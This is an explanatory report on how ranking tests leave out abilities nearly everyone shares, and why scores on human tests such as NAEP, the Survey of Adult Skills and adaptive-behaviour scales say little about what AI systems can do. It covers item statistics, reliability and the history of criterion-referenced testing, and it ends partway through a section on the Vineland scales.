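# Measuring the abilities all people share, and why tests that rank people leave them out

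## Why tests that rank people leave out what everyone can do

A standardised test is a set of questions that many people answer under the same conditions and that examiners mark by the same rules. Most such tests exist to tell people apart. A university wants to know which applicants are likely to cope with a course, and an employer with ten vacancies and two hundred candidates has to rank them. A question that every candidate answers correctly doesn't help to separate them, so test developers remove it. As a result, the tests leave out many basic abilities, such as knowing that an object still exists when a cloth covers it, following a simple spoken request, or finding a way across a cluttered room. An ability of this sort, which nearly all healthy adults have, is called a shared competence. Leaving these abilities out does little harm when people take the test, because examiners can assume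 that people have them, but examiners cannot assume this of an AI system.

In *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, a 2021 chapter published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Ernest Davis observed that test designers take important human abilities for granted and so do not test them. His main example is common-sense knowledge, and another is knowing the limits of one's own knowledge. No test gives marks for answering "I don't know", and at most the scoring rules remove the average gain from random guessing. Davis noted that a program of the time might answer a question from a New York State eighth-grade exam about what happens to the particles in a block of iron when it melts, yet fail to answer whether a watermelon can be folded. No exam board would include the watermelon question, since hardly any pupil would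 get it wrong. Davis's examples of AI failure date from about 2020 and do not show what current systems can do, but his argument about test design does not depend on them.

The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1*, which contains his chapter, explains that psychologists rarely assess basic cognitive skills in adults because adults without severe disabilities hardly differ in them. These skills include moving through a complex physical environment, understanding basic language and knowing the basic rules of the world. Tests of them do exist for studying animals, young children and patients with brain damage.

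Descriptions of jobs have the same gap. In a well-known 2017 study, Frey and Osborne asked AI researchers which of 70 occupations a machine could take over, using task lists from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database. In the opening chapter of the OECD volume, Révai, Staneva and Baret point out that nobody knows whether the AI researchers allowed for abilities that a job requires but the database omits because all healthy people have them, such as vision and common-sense reasoning. CADE's *OECD releases framework to evaluate AI capabilities against human skills* reports that the OECD project later developed its own scales for AI, which cover nine domains, including vision and the handling of objects.

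### How test developers choose questions

The developers of a ranking test write more questions than they need and try them out, often by mixing unscored trial questions into a live exam so that students make a real effort on them. They then calculate two figures for each trial question. Item difficulty (p) is the share of test takers who answer the question correctly, so a high p means an easy question. Item discrimination is how well the question separates high scorers from low scorers. A simple way to calculate it is to split the test takers into an upper and a lower half by total score, then subtract the lower half's share of correct answers from the upper half's. A question that both halves answer equally well has a discrimination of zero.

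The developers keep questions with a middling p and high discrimination. Then they estimate the reliability of the whole test, which is how consistently it ranks the same people when they retake it. If the ranking changes a lot between sittings, they replace the weakest questions and try again.

*Greater Test Scores Often Mean Less Authentic Learning* (2019), on Gadfly on the Wall Blog, reports rough numbers for this selection from W. James Popham, a former president of the American Educational Research Association. A question that 40 to 60 per cent of test takers get right may go on the test, but developers usually drop one that 80 per cent or more get right, whatever its importance or quality. These are a critic's rules of thumb, reported second-hand, but they agree with the arithmetic below. An article on Edutopia, a website about education, describes a side effect. The questions that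 spread scores most are those that about half the students answer correctly, and a question that better-off children tend to get right and poorer children tend to get wrong often falls in that range. Many questions linked to family background therefore stay on the test.

### The arithmetic of an easy question

If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0, and a proportion p of test takers answer correctly, then the variance of the marks, the usual measure of how far they spread, is p(1 − p). The variance is largest, at 0.25, when half the group answers correctly. It falls to 0.16 at p = 0.8, to 0.0099 at p = 0.99, and to zero when everyone answers correctly.

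Counting pairs illustrates the formula. Among 100 people there are 4,950 pairs, and a question helps to order a pair only if one person passes it and the other fails. If 50 pass and 50 fail, the question separates 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs. If 99 pass and one fails, it separates 99, and if everyone passes, it separates none. The discrimination index also falls as fewer people fail. It can reach 1 when half the people pass (p = 0.5), but with a single failure it cannot exceed 0.02, however well the question is written, because the shares of correct answers in the upper and lower halves can differ by at most one person in fifty.

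Many large modern tests rest on item response theory, a family of statistical models in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the person's ability. In a common version the chance is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the person's ability, b is the ability at which someone has an even chance on the question, and a is how steeply the chance rises around that point. The information that the question yields about a person's ability is

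I = a²P(1 − P)

The information from each question adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total. With a = 1, a question the person has an even chance of passing gives 0.25 units of information, and one the person will almost certainly pass (P = 0.99) gives 0.0099. A developer would need about 25 of the near-certain questions to learn as much as from one even-odds question.

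The capital P refers to a person at a particular level of ability, and the small p refers to a group. The distinction matters because an easy question is uninformative only about people well above its level. It is a good question for someone who could plausibly get it right or wrong. Test developers therefore make different versions for different groups, as they did with Raven's Progressive Matrices, a family of intelligence tests in which the test taker picks the piece that completes a pattern. Yang and Kunda (2023), in *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices*, recount that the first published version, from 1938, had 60 puzzles in five sets of rising difficulty. A harder version was drafted in 1943 for the British War Office Selection Boards, which needed to separate the candidates at the top. An easier version in colour, for children under 11 among others, spread out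 the scores at the bottom. In each case the developers chose puzzles at a level of difficulty where the intended test takers would differ.

Suppose five people take a test of four questions. The developer considers adding a fifth question that all of them would answer correctly: "Somebody puts a coin in a box and closes the lid. Where is the coin?"

| Test taker | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Score on four | Coin question | Score on five |
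|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Carla | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Dev | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Eve | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Everybody gains a mark. The order stays the same, and so do the gaps between neighbours and the variance of the scores, which is 2 before and after. The standard estimate of reliability even gets worse. For questions marked right or wrong, psychologists commonly use the Kuder–Richardson formula:

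reliability = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of p(1 − p) over all questions / variance of total scores)

where k is the number of questions. For the four-question test the sum is 0.16 + 0.24 + 0.24 + 0.16 = 0.8, and the estimate is 4/3 × (1 − 0.8/2) = 0.80. The coin question adds nothing to the sum and nothing to the variance, but it raises k to 5, and the estimate drops to 5/4 × 0.6 = 0.75. The ranking is exactly as trustworthy as it was. The formula simply spreads the same amount of agreement between questions over one question more. A developer who goes by the statistics will strike the coin question out.

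Now suppose a computer program takes the test, answers the first four questions correctly and gets the coin question wrong. On the four-question test it ties with Ana for first place. On the five-question test it ties with Ben for second, which still looks like a strong result. Only someone who looks at the coin question separately will notice that the program lacks an ability that even Eve has. Five of the six test takers now pass the coin question, so its variance rises from zero to about 0.14, and a question that was useless for ranking the five people now helps to distinguish among the six test takers.

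### Standing among others, or meeting a standard

A norm-referenced test measures where a person stands relative to other people. A criterion-referenced test measures what a person can do, regardless of how others perform. The psychologist Robert Glaser introduced the term "criterion-referenced" in 1963, after he had run into the problem of questions that everyone passes.

Popham recounts Glaser's experience with tests that rank people in ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014). During the Second World War, Glaser tested trainees for bomber crews by comparing each man's score with those of earlier trainees. The scores were well spread, and the method suited an air force with a limited number of places. In the late 1950s he took up programmed instruction, in which pupils work through material in small steps and have to get each step right before they go on. Writers revised the material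 until it worked, often for essentially all pupils. Scores then bunched at the top of the test, which is called a ceiling effect. The tests could no longer distinguish between pupils, so they were worthless by the usual standards of measurement.

Glaser proposed comparing a score with a described body of knowledge or skill instead of with other people's scores. Popham gives the example of a list of 250 hard words that pupils study for a year. A test on a representative sample of the list can support the conclusion that a pupil can spell 90 per cent of the words. A norm-referenced reading of the same result might put the pupil at the 98th percentile or the 30th, depending on how well the comparison group spells.

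In 1969 Popham and T. R. Husek pointed out that item variance, item discrimination and the usual estimates of reliability all depend on differences between test takers, and that a criterion-referenced test may have good reason to show none. If every pupil has learned to add fractions, every pupil should pass the questions on fractions. The variance is then zero and the reliability formula no longer works, but the test is not at fault. A developer who deletes the fraction questions for these reasons removes the evidence that the test was meant to collect. Popham and Husek concluded that a question belongs on a criterion-referenced test if it represents the skill being tested, even if nobody fails it.

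Woodson's *The Issue of Item and Test Variance for Criterion-Referenced Tests* called this position an error because it judges a question by statistics from one sample of people. A companion paper, *Classical Test Theory and Criterion-Referenced Scales*, makes the underlying point that classical figures for difficulty, discrimination and reliability depend heavily on the people who took the test, whom Woodson calls the calibration sample. The objection is fair, and it is useful for the question of shared competence. Passing a question that nobody could ever fail would be no evidence of anything, but a question that shows no variance among adults may show plenty in a wider group. The coin question would separate adults from young infants, and in the example above it separated five people from a program. Popham and Husek's critics and supporters can agree that a p of 0.99 describes a question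 together with a population, and that it has to be recalculated when the population changes.

Writers also disagreed about the word "criterion". Livingston (1980), in *Comments on criterion-referenced testing*, finds two ideas in Glaser's essay, an absolute standard of performance and an exact description of the behaviour being tested, and notes that later writers gave them different weight. *Criterion-Referenced Tests*, a 1972 conference paper, remarks that definitions then varied so much that the same test could be norm-referenced under one and criterion-referenced under another. Popham held in 2014 that the labels properly belong to interpretations of scores, not to tests. For example, a school district can write a test of whether pupils have mastered three mathematical skills and later compile percentile tables for it without changing the test.

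It is harder to find out what someone can do from a test built for ranking than to rank people with a test built to measure what they can do. A score on a ranking test reflects only the questions its developers kept. They removed the easy ones years before, so reinterpreting the score can't show how the test taker would have answered them.

### Robust effects that rank people badly

The experimental tradition in psychology tries to identify mental processes that all people share, while the correlational tradition, which includes IQ testing, studies how people differ. *Can we measure individual differences in cognitive measures reliably via smartphones?* describes this division, which goes back to the psychologist Lee Cronbach.

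In the Stroop task, a classic of the experimental tradition, people name the colour of the ink in which a word appears. They are slower when the word is the name of another colour, such as "red" in blue ink. In one large project that repeated well-known experiments in many laboratories, the Stroop effect appeared in every attempt. But such a dependable effect does not necessarily make a dependable test that ranks people by how distractible they are.

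Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, checked this for seven such tasks. They recruited students for three studies, of 50, 62 and 42 people, and had each student do the same tasks in two 90-minute sessions about three weeks apart. The numbers of trials were large: 720 for the Stroop task in each session. The researchers then asked how well the order of the students in the first session matched the order in the second, using the intraclass correlation:

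ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + variance between sessions + error variance)

A value of 1 means differences between people account for all the variation in scores, and 0 means they account for none. By a common convention, 0.4 is moderate, 0.6 is good and 0.8 is excellent.

| Measure | What it captures | ICC |
|---|---|---|
| Stroop, response time | Slowing when word and ink colour conflict | 0.60 and 0.66 |
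| Flanker, response time | Slowing when neighbouring arrows point the wrong way | 0.40 and 0.57 |
| Stop-signal (integration method) | Time needed to cancel a response | 0.36 and 0.49 |
| Go/no-go, wrong presses | Failure to hold back a response | 0.76 and 0.76 |
| Posner cueing | Benefit from an arrow that shows where to look | 0.70 |
| SNARC, response time | Faster left-hand responses to small numbers | 0.22 |
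| Navon, global precedence | Faster responses to a large letter than to the small letters that compose it | 0 |
| UPPS-P questionnaire | Self-reported impulsiveness | 0.70 to 0.91 |

Where a row has two single figures, they come from two separate groups of students. The Stroop effect, the most famous of the set, ranked students fairly consistently across sessions. The paradox is clearest in the Navon task. As a group, students responded faster to the large letter, by about the same amount in each session, but a student's rank in the first session did not predict their rank in the second. The questionnaire, which was designed to measure differences between people, ranked students more consistently than nearly all the laboratory tasks.

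The formula shows how this can happen. If an effect has an error variance of 100 and a variance between people of 100, and we ignore differences between sessions, the ICC is 0.5. If people resemble each other more, so that the variance between them is only 25, the ICC falls to 0.2, even though the measurement is as precise as before. The resemblance helps experimenters, because variation between people makes an average effect harder to detect. Hedge and colleagues conclude that such tasks tend to be poor at ranking people for the same reasons that they produce robust effects. *Test-retest reliability for common tasks in vision science* restates a suggestion that the tasks that became popular may be those in which individuals differ least, since those gave the most repeatable results. Test developers, in contrast, select for differences between people.

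The samples were small and consisted mostly of young women at one university, and some of the estimates are imprecise. The 95 per cent interval for the SNARC figure, for example, runs from 0 to 0.49. These effects can also be measured more reliably. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* reports versions of the flanker task and of a combined Simon and Stroop task that gave reliable individual differences in fewer than 100 trials, using an added demand that makes people process the conflicting information. People do differ in how much conflict slows them, and tests can be designed to measure those differences. Researchers also disagree about how much low reliability affects comparisons between groups. Hedge and colleagues thought that the tasks could still be used to compare groups that lie far enough apart, while *Clarifying the reliability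 paradox* argues that poor reliability makes differences between groups look smaller as well.

Even so, an effect can have a reliability of zero and still be a real and dependable feature of human minds, which is the point that matters for shared competence. Someone who looked only at the reliability column would discard the Navon effect as noise.

### What the general factor leaves out

The best-known product of the correlational tradition is the general factor of intelligence, or g. Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one test of mental ability tend to do well on others, such as vocabulary, number series and puzzles with shapes. He proposed that one general ability underlies performance on all of them. Yang and Kunda explain that many psychologists regard Raven's matrices as the best single-format measure of g because they correlate strongly with other intelligence tests.

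In its simplest form the model says that

score of person i on test j = m_j + w_j × g_i + e_ij

Here m_j is the average score on test j, g_i is how far person i stands above or below the average person, w_j is how strongly test j depends on g, and e_ij is everything else. Analysts estimate the weights from the correlations between tests. To calculate a correlation, they first subtract each test's average from its scores, which removes m_j. If everyone in the population could solve ten more puzzles, the averages would rise but the correlations would stay the same. Each person's g would also stay the same, because their standing relative to others would not change.

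A competence that everyone shares is part of m_j. A test that everyone passes has no variance, so it correlates with nothing and its weight on g is zero or undefined, even though the ability behind it may be indispensable. Yang and Kunda mention height and weight as factors whose contributions to athletic ability can be worked out from data on athletes. The same data would show no contribution from having a heart, since every athlete has one. Yang and Kunda also distinguish factors from components. Factors are separate influences on how results vary, whereas the components of a system have to work together, and the system stops if one of them fails. Asking what percentage of the variation something explains makes sense only for factors.

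Psychologists disagree about whether g is a real cause inside people or only a convenient summary of the correlations, but the argument here holds either way. Even if g is as real as height, researchers infer it from differences between people, and those differences don't show what people have in common. A high score on a test that measures g well is therefore evidence that a person ranks high among people. It is evidence of a wide range of abilities only if we also know that the test taker is a person, with the abilities people normally have.

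### The case for ranking tests

It would be mostly unfair to criticise norm-referenced tests for this. According to Frederiksen and White, their early use was chiefly to select students for a programme or to assess the results of teaching, and selection requires a ranking. Popham, who spent much of his career promoting the criterion-referenced alternative, grants that comparing people was a straightforward way for the armed forces to fill a limited number of openings, and that it helps schools decide which pupils would gain most from remedial or advanced teaching. Whether the people who rank highest go on to do better work is a separate question of criterion validity, meaning how well a score predicts an outcome that matters outside the test. A test that could not rank people reliably would have little chance of predicting who will do better.

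Leaving out the easy questions also saves time. Candidates have limited time and patience, and by the information formula an hour of near-certain questions yields about as much information as a couple of minutes of well-chosen ones. If 99 adults in 100 can do something, an examiner who assumes that everyone can will be wrong about only one person in 100. People do ask when that is too many errors. In Britain, a driving examiner has every candidate read a number plate at a set distance before the drive, although nearly all of them can, and a neurologist asks a patient with a head injury what year it is.

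The defence holds as long as the test takers come from the population on which the developers tried out the questions. Davis writes that when a person does well on a test, an observer can conclude with some confidence that the person knows the material or can do the tasks, but he considers the same conclusion "altogether unreliable" for an AI system. The difficulty ratings do not carry over to AI systems either, because the p of every question comes from people's answers. For the scores to mean the same thing, the test would need measurement invariance, meaning that it relates to the underlying trait in the same way in both groups. No amount of data from human candidates can establish that for a machine. Davis gives the example of translation. An examiner has no reason to check whether a person who can turn English into good French can also answer a question put in French, because presumably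 they can, but the translation programs Davis had in mind could not answer any such questions.

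## Surveys of what nearly everyone can do: the US national assessment and the Survey of Adult Skills

A government that wants to know what its population can do does not need to rank anyone, so it has no reason to avoid questions that nearly everyone answers correctly. Two large surveys describe whole populations in this way. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) has tested samples of American schoolchildren since 1969. The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, often called PIAAC after the programme that runs it, tests adults aged 16 to 65 and had its first round in 2012. Both include easy questions and publish the share of people who can do easy things. Although neither was designed to measure shared competence, both come closer to measuring it than an entrance exam does.

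### Tyler's plan

*The NAEP Primer* (Beaton, Rogers and colleagues, 2011) traces the assessment back to Francis Keppel, whom President Kennedy appointed to run the federal Office of Education in 1962. Keppel looked up the 1867 law that created his office and found that the office was supposed to report every year on the progress of American students, which it had not done once in nearly a century. College entrance tests could not provide this information, because only a small and select group of students took them.

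Keppel asked Ralph Tyler, a specialist in curricula and evaluation, how the country might measure the quality of its schools. Tyler's plan called for some exercises that nearly all children of a given age could do, some that about half could do, and some that only a few could do. The reports would give the percentage of children who succeeded at each exercise, and no child would receive a score. Time's *Federal Aid*, an article from the planning stage, explains that only a sample of children would take the tests and none would take the whole set.

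There were also political reasons for this design. Many educators feared a national test that would dictate what schools taught. According to *The NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessment* (Stedman, 2009), the planners therefore dropped the idea of measuring individual schools, districts and states. They also decided to report national results exercise by exercise and let outside panels of educators and citizens interpret them.

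The technical committee, led by the Princeton statistician John Tukey, wanted exercises that meant something to a reader without training, such as understanding a newspaper item. *NAEP, Report Cards and Education* (Stake, 2007) describes this as a commitment to criterion-referenced testing. Committee member Lee Cronbach recalled that they tried to keep the questions from depending on particular lessons, so that a pupil who had never studied deserts could still think through a question about desert ecology.

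In the early assessments, up to 12 pupils at a school sat together for less than an hour and worked through one booklet. Other groups received different booklets, so that the assessment covered all the exercises without overloading anyone. Pupils heard the instructions and questions on tape, so that poor readers could still show what they knew about science. In reading tests, the tape contained only the instructions.

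With this arrangement, easy exercises stop being a statistical nuisance. If n children, drawn at random, try an exercise and a proportion p succeed, the standard error of that proportion is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

In a simple random sample of 2,000 children, the standard error of the pass rate is about 1.1 percentage points when half succeed and about 0.5 when 95 per cent do. The error is smaller at 95 per cent because the variance of the answers, p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate, is smaller. NAEP sampled schools first and then pupils within them, which made its real errors larger, but the variance affects them in the same way. A small variance makes an easy question useless for ranking people, but it lets a survey estimate the pass rate more precisely.

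### The easiest exercises

The Iowa Department of Public Instruction's *Iowa Title III, ESEA Assessment Report to U.S.O.E* (1972) includes some of the first science exercises and their national pass rates. Iowa tested its own pupils on exercises that NAEP had released and compared the results with the national figures.

| Exercise | Age | Correct nationally |
|---|---|---|
| Told that big leaves usually give off more water than little ones, pick the leaf that gives off most | 9 | 89% |
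| Does the number thirteen bring bad luck? | 9 | 74% |
| Say how to make a bulb light with a wire and a battery | 9 | 61% |
| Do you believe that women can be successful scientists? | 13 | 94% |
| Explain by natural selection why giraffes have long necks | 13 | 38% |
| The same giraffe question | 17 | 58% |
| Pick the set of weighings that best shows one object to be heavier | 17 | 81% |
| Say how much a cube's volume grows when its sides double | 17 | 33% |

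The hardest exercises for 17-year-olds had a national pass rate of 3 per cent. At least a dozen of the 58 exercises for nine-year-olds had pass rates of 80 per cent or more, the level at which, by Popham's rule of thumb, developers of ranking tests usually start to discard questions. These are released exercises, and their mix of difficulty may differ from that of the full pool, but the range of pass rates fits Tyler's intention.

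The leaf exercise comes nearest to a shared competence. The question includes the rule, so a child who knows no botany can answer by comparing sizes in pictures and applying a one-step instruction. The 94 per cent for women scientists measures a belief, and a child could hold the opposite belief without lacking any ability. Identifying a shared competence therefore requires checking what the exercise requires as well as how many children pass it.

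The pass rate for a question depends heavily on who answers it. For the giraffe question, the rate was 20 points higher at age 17 than at age 13, though the wording was the same. In Iowa, 98.8 per cent of fourth-graders and 99.6 per cent of seventh-graders passed the same exercise, so it measured very little by the age of nine or ten, though it might have measured a good deal at the age of four.

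Iowa also calculated a standard estimate of reliability, which for questions marked right or wrong is the same as the Kuder–Richardson formula. The estimate was 0.85 for the fourth-grade exercises, 0.80 for the seventh and 0.85 for the twelfth. The tests could still rank pupils reliably despite the easy exercises, because there were enough harder ones to spread the scores. Keeping easy questions takes testing time, but it need not make a test unreliable.

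### The change to a single scale

Beaton and colleagues thought the reports were the weak part of the early assessment. They gave one result after another and left readers to work out what the results meant for science or mathematics as a whole. NAEP then began to publish the average percentage of correct answers across a subject, but that figure could change whenever the exercises did. Suppose a pool has three exercises with pass rates of 90, 50 and 10 per cent, so the average is 50. If NAEP replaces the hardest with one that has a pass rate of 50 per cent, the average rises to 63 even if the children know no more than before.

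In 1983 the Educational Testing Service (ETS) took over the assessment and applied item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each exercise separately from the ability of the pupils. Exercises repeated across booklets or years could then link the results, so pupils who answered different questions received results on the same scale. This let ETS compare 9-year-olds with 17-year-olds, retire old exercises and connect new results to those from the 1970s.

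The reading scale had a mean of 250.5 and a standard deviation of 50 across all three age groups. ETS marked five points on it for the public: 150 (rudimentary), 200 (basic), 250 (intermediate), 300 (adept) and 350 (advanced). Staff then described what most pupils at each point could do that pupils lower down probably could not.

The new method had trouble with pupils who answered everything correctly. In item response theory, the chance of a correct answer keeps rising with ability, so the ability that best fits a perfect paper is infinite, and the software of the time gave no estimate. Leaving these pupils out would have biased the national figures. ETS therefore drew five random values for each pupil from the range of abilities that the pupil's answers made likely, and used them only to calculate results for groups, so NAEP still gave no individual scores.

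Stedman reports that Tyler was dismayed by the takeover and saw ETS as a stronghold of specialists preoccupied with the bell curve. Other critics called the reading scale a fiction that had no connection with teaching. The criticism has some substance. The points 300 and 350 lie one and two standard deviations above the mean, and the point for rudimentary reading lies two below it. These points began as positions on a curve, and the descriptions of what pupils could do came afterwards. In a normal distribution, about 16 per cent of all test takers would reach 300 and about 2 per cent would reach 350, whatever they could do. The proportion is higher among 17-year-olds, since the curve pools three ages.

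The choice of exercises also changed. Stake explains that when each exercise has to make sense on its own, a committee can choose it for what the public can learn from it. Once the exercises have to add up to one score for a subject, the committee checks whether each one correlates with the rest. An exercise that nearly all pupils pass barely correlates with the others, for the reasons given in the previous section, so the committee is again under pressure to remove it, even though nobody is ranking individuals.

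Stedman gives an example of how the form of a report can affect its conclusion. In 1986 analysts used the percentage of correct answers on history questions to conclude that most high-school juniors had some basic information about American history. The 1988 history report used levels and concluded that most students, across the grades it tested, had a limited grasp of the subject. The two assessments also differed, so the levels may not explain the whole difference. He adds that scale scores and percentages correct showed similar trends in several reports. The scale worked for tracking change over time, but readers no longer got a plain list of things that nine in ten children could do.

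For most purposes, readers of the results still have only scale scores. K-12 Dive reported that 9-year-olds' scores on the 2024–25 national assessment were 4 points higher than in 2022 in both reading and mathematics. A parent can conclude from this that reading has improved, but can't tell which texts more children can now read.

### Who counts as everyone

Education Week (1985) reported that the first results on the new scale showed that virtually all 13- and 17-year-olds could read basic material, and did not support the view that large percentages of Americans were illiterate. Among 9-year-olds, 90.6 per cent reached the lowest point on the scale in 1971 and 92.3 per cent in 1984, according to the federal figures in *Percent of students at or above selected reading score levels*.

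The samples left out some of the people most likely to fail. After its 1979–80 assessment, NAEP stopped testing 17-year-olds who had left school, because finding them cost too much. Before 1983 it also excluded pupils with special needs and kept no record of how many there were. From then on, schools listed these pupils and explained each exclusion. A few missing pupils may make little difference to a trend in average scores, but they matter much more to a claim that 98 or 99 per cent can do something, because the excluded group can easily be larger than the group that failed.

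### Adults who cannot find the answer in a short text

The Survey of Adult Skills tests adults in their homes on literacy, numeracy and problem solving. It reports literacy on a scale from 0 to 500, divided into Levels 1 to 5 and a band below Level 1. An adult with a given score has about a two-in-three chance of correctly answering a question at the same point on the scale, with a higher chance on easier questions and a lower one on harder questions.

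In one of the easiest literacy tasks in the first round, adults read a short report on a union election with a small table of votes and had to identify which of three candidates had received the fewest. The task is below Level 1. Adults at Level 1 can usually find a clearly marked piece of information in a short text or a list, while those below it can at most understand short, simple sentences.

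In the 2023 round, an average of about 26 per cent of adults in the participating OECD countries scored at Level 1 or below in literacy. Some of them read well in another language, but the survey tests people in the languages of the country where they live. Even so, the figure is far too high for an examiner to assume that any adult can use the information in a page of ordinary text. This kind of reading is therefore not a shared competence as this report uses the term, although people who read all day may easily think it is. It is also easy to overestimate what knowledge people share. In the small American survey of 1960 that Time mentions, 24 per cent of high-school seniors could not pick out the first words of the national anthem from a list.

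Reading a notice correctly is a real achievement for an AI system, since a substantial minority of adults find it hard. But it does not show that the system has the abilities those adults do have. Someone who scores below Level 1 can still recognise a neighbour, follow a conversation and carry a tray through a crowded room.

### Experts rate AI on the adult survey

In 2016 the OECD used the survey to assess AI. It showed the questions to a panel of about a dozen computer scientists, who judged whether the technology of the day could answer them, rather than running programs on the questions. The OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* reports that the experts rated AI as about equal to adults at Level 2 in literacy, numeracy and problem solving. More than half of adults in OECD countries scored at Level 2 or below in the survey results then available.

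The OECD repeated the exercise for literacy and numeracy in 2021–22. The OECD's *The relevance of information-processing skills in rapidly changing societies* reports that this time experts judged that AI could answer around 80 per cent of the literacy questions, more than most adults could. They thought it could answer most of the easy ones, which typically ask people to find information in short texts or identify basic vocabulary. The experts disagreed more about numeracy. Some imagined a separate program built for each kind of question, while others imagined a single system that had to handle them all, which is much harder.

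Because the experts rated actual questions instead of judging whether a machine could do a whole job, they could see exactly what each task involved, and the OECD could put the same questions to a new panel later. But the ratings are still opinions about what programs could do, and the panels were small. The ratings are also out of date. The OECD expected large language models to solve all the survey's questions within a few years, and widely used models now routinely find a date in a notice or the lowest number in a short table, so we can no longer learn much from the literacy test about where such systems fall short.

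The comparison with Level 2 adults also never meant that AI had those adults' abilities. The OECD itself gave the example of counting the objects in a picture, which tests whether a person can count but also tests whether a machine can recognise the objects. A system may also do well on a test but fail at slightly different tasks.

The OECD turned to experts partly because AI developers test the abilities they are working on, and their benchmarks tend to leave out tasks that are too easy or too hard for current systems, much as an entrance exam leaves out easy questions. Expert ratings can cover the missing tasks, but only if someone thinks to list them.

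### Schooled skills

In an OECD chapter on using educational tests to assess AI, Samuel Greiff and Jan Dörendahl compare several large assessments, including NAEP and the Survey of Adult Skills. Each mostly tests skills close to school subjects, such as reading, mathematics and science. Some assessments have added broader skills, such as problem solving, but they have paid less attention to basic cognitive skills, such as working memory. Greiff and Dörendahl say this is partly because ministries are less interested in measuring basic cognitive skills, since education changes them less than it changes reading or mathematics.

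The same reasoning applies more strongly to abilities that children acquire without schooling, such as knowing that a hidden object still exists. A ministry can do little with the knowledge that all its citizens have them. Tyler's design could have included such abilities, since it could report a pass rate of 99 per cent as a finding. But its purpose was to measure the progress of education, and an exercise that every child could do before starting school would not have helped to measure that.

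When the surveys do test these abilities, they do so by accident and cannot separate them from the rest of the task. The leaf exercise needs eyesight, a grasp of relative size and an understanding of the instruction. Some of the Iowa fourth-graders who missed it chose a smaller leaf, and 3.3 per cent of the whole group ticked "I don't know", an option that NAEP offered on most of these questions. Nearly all of those who missed it could probably tell a big leaf from a small one, but had misunderstood the instruction or lost attention. A wrong choice by a computer program would not justify the same assumption, and it would not show which of the three abilities the program lacked.

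## People who score low on tests but manage daily life

When a psychologist decides whether a child with a low test score has an intellectual disability, the decision can determine which school the child attends and what help the family gets. American psychologists once based this decision largely on an IQ score. They now also have to find out how the person manages at home, at school or work, and with other people. Psychologists call the skills a person has learned and uses in daily life adaptive behaviour. Many of these skills, such as getting dressed or crossing a road, are shared competences.

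### Why a low IQ score is not enough for a diagnosis

*The Relation between Intelligence and Adaptive Behavior* (Alexander, 2017) recounts how IQ scores became the way to diagnose intellectual disability. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon introduced the first intelligence test in 1905 to find French children who needed special teaching. Henry Goddard had it translated and brought it to the United States in 1908, where psychologists used it for diagnosis. In 1916 Lewis Terman published a revision that gave a range of IQ scores for each degree of disability, and the score soon replaced a clinician's own examination of the person.

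Some testers had doubts. Fred Kuhlmann wrote in 1911 that a person is normal if he can look after himself, earn enough for his needs and keep up with the average of the society his parents live in. A boy could therefore count as disabled in one social setting and normal in another. Edgar Doll turned this idea into the Vineland Social Maturity Scale in 1936, with items on self-help, self-direction, getting about, communication and occupation. The American Association on Mental Deficiency included adaptive behaviour alongside intelligence in its 1961 manual, but schools went on placing children in special classes because of their IQ scores.

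In 1969 the President's Committee on Mental Retardation, a federal advisory body, helped bring together 92 teachers, parents, officials and researchers to discuss children in inner-city schools. "Mentally retarded" was the official term at the time. The conference report, *The Six-Hour Retarded Child*, describes a child who is "retarded from 9 to 3, five days a week" because of an IQ score alone. The participants agreed that many children with this label coped well everywhere except the classroom. Wilson Riles, a California education official, told them that his state placed children with Spanish surnames in special education at about three times the rate for white children, and black children at nearly four times the rate for white children. The conference recommended that assessors look at a child's behaviour at home and in the neighbourhood, and withhold the label if that behaviour did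 not match the test score.

The committee, later renamed PCPID, came to call the report a landmark. But its main claim was a judgement shared by people who knew these children, and the placement rates do not prove it. Unfair tests would produce such rates, but so would poverty that had really held the children back, and Riles himself asked how much was due to their surroundings. To find out, someone would have to observe the children outside school, as the conference recommended.

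The courts and Congress then pushed schools in the same direction. Families sued Riles, by then the head of California's schools, and in 1972 a court required schools to use more than an intelligence test before placing a child in a special class. A 1975 federal law guaranteed schooling to all disabled children and helped make it standard to use both kinds of measure.

A diagnosis of intellectual disability today has three requirements, which the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities (AAIDD) and the American Psychiatric Association word slightly differently. First, the person must have significant limits in intellectual functioning, usually an IQ of about 70 or below, with an allowance for measurement error. Second, they must have significant limits in adaptive behaviour. The AAIDD defines these as a score about two standard deviations below average in conceptual,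 social or practical skills, while the American Psychiatric Association's manual, DSM-5-TR, requires difficulties that restrict daily life in more than one setting unless the person has support. Third, the limits must begin during development, which the AAIDD's 2021 manual defines as before the age of 22. DSM-5-TR also grades severity by everyday functioning, and no longer by IQ.

### How the Vineland scales work

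After several revisions, Doll's scale is now the Vineland Adaptive Behavior Scales, one of the most widely used instruments of its kind. The assessor usually interviews someone who knows the person well, such as a parent or carer, instead of giving the person tasks.

| Domain | What it covers | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | Listening, speaking, reading and writing | Follows an instruction with two steps |
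| Daily living skills | Self-care, housework, getting about in the community | Checks for traffic before crossing a road |
| Socialisation | Relationships, play and leisure, coping with demands | Takes turns in a game |
| Motor skills (mainly for young children) | Large movements and use of the hands | Climbs stairs, uses scissors |

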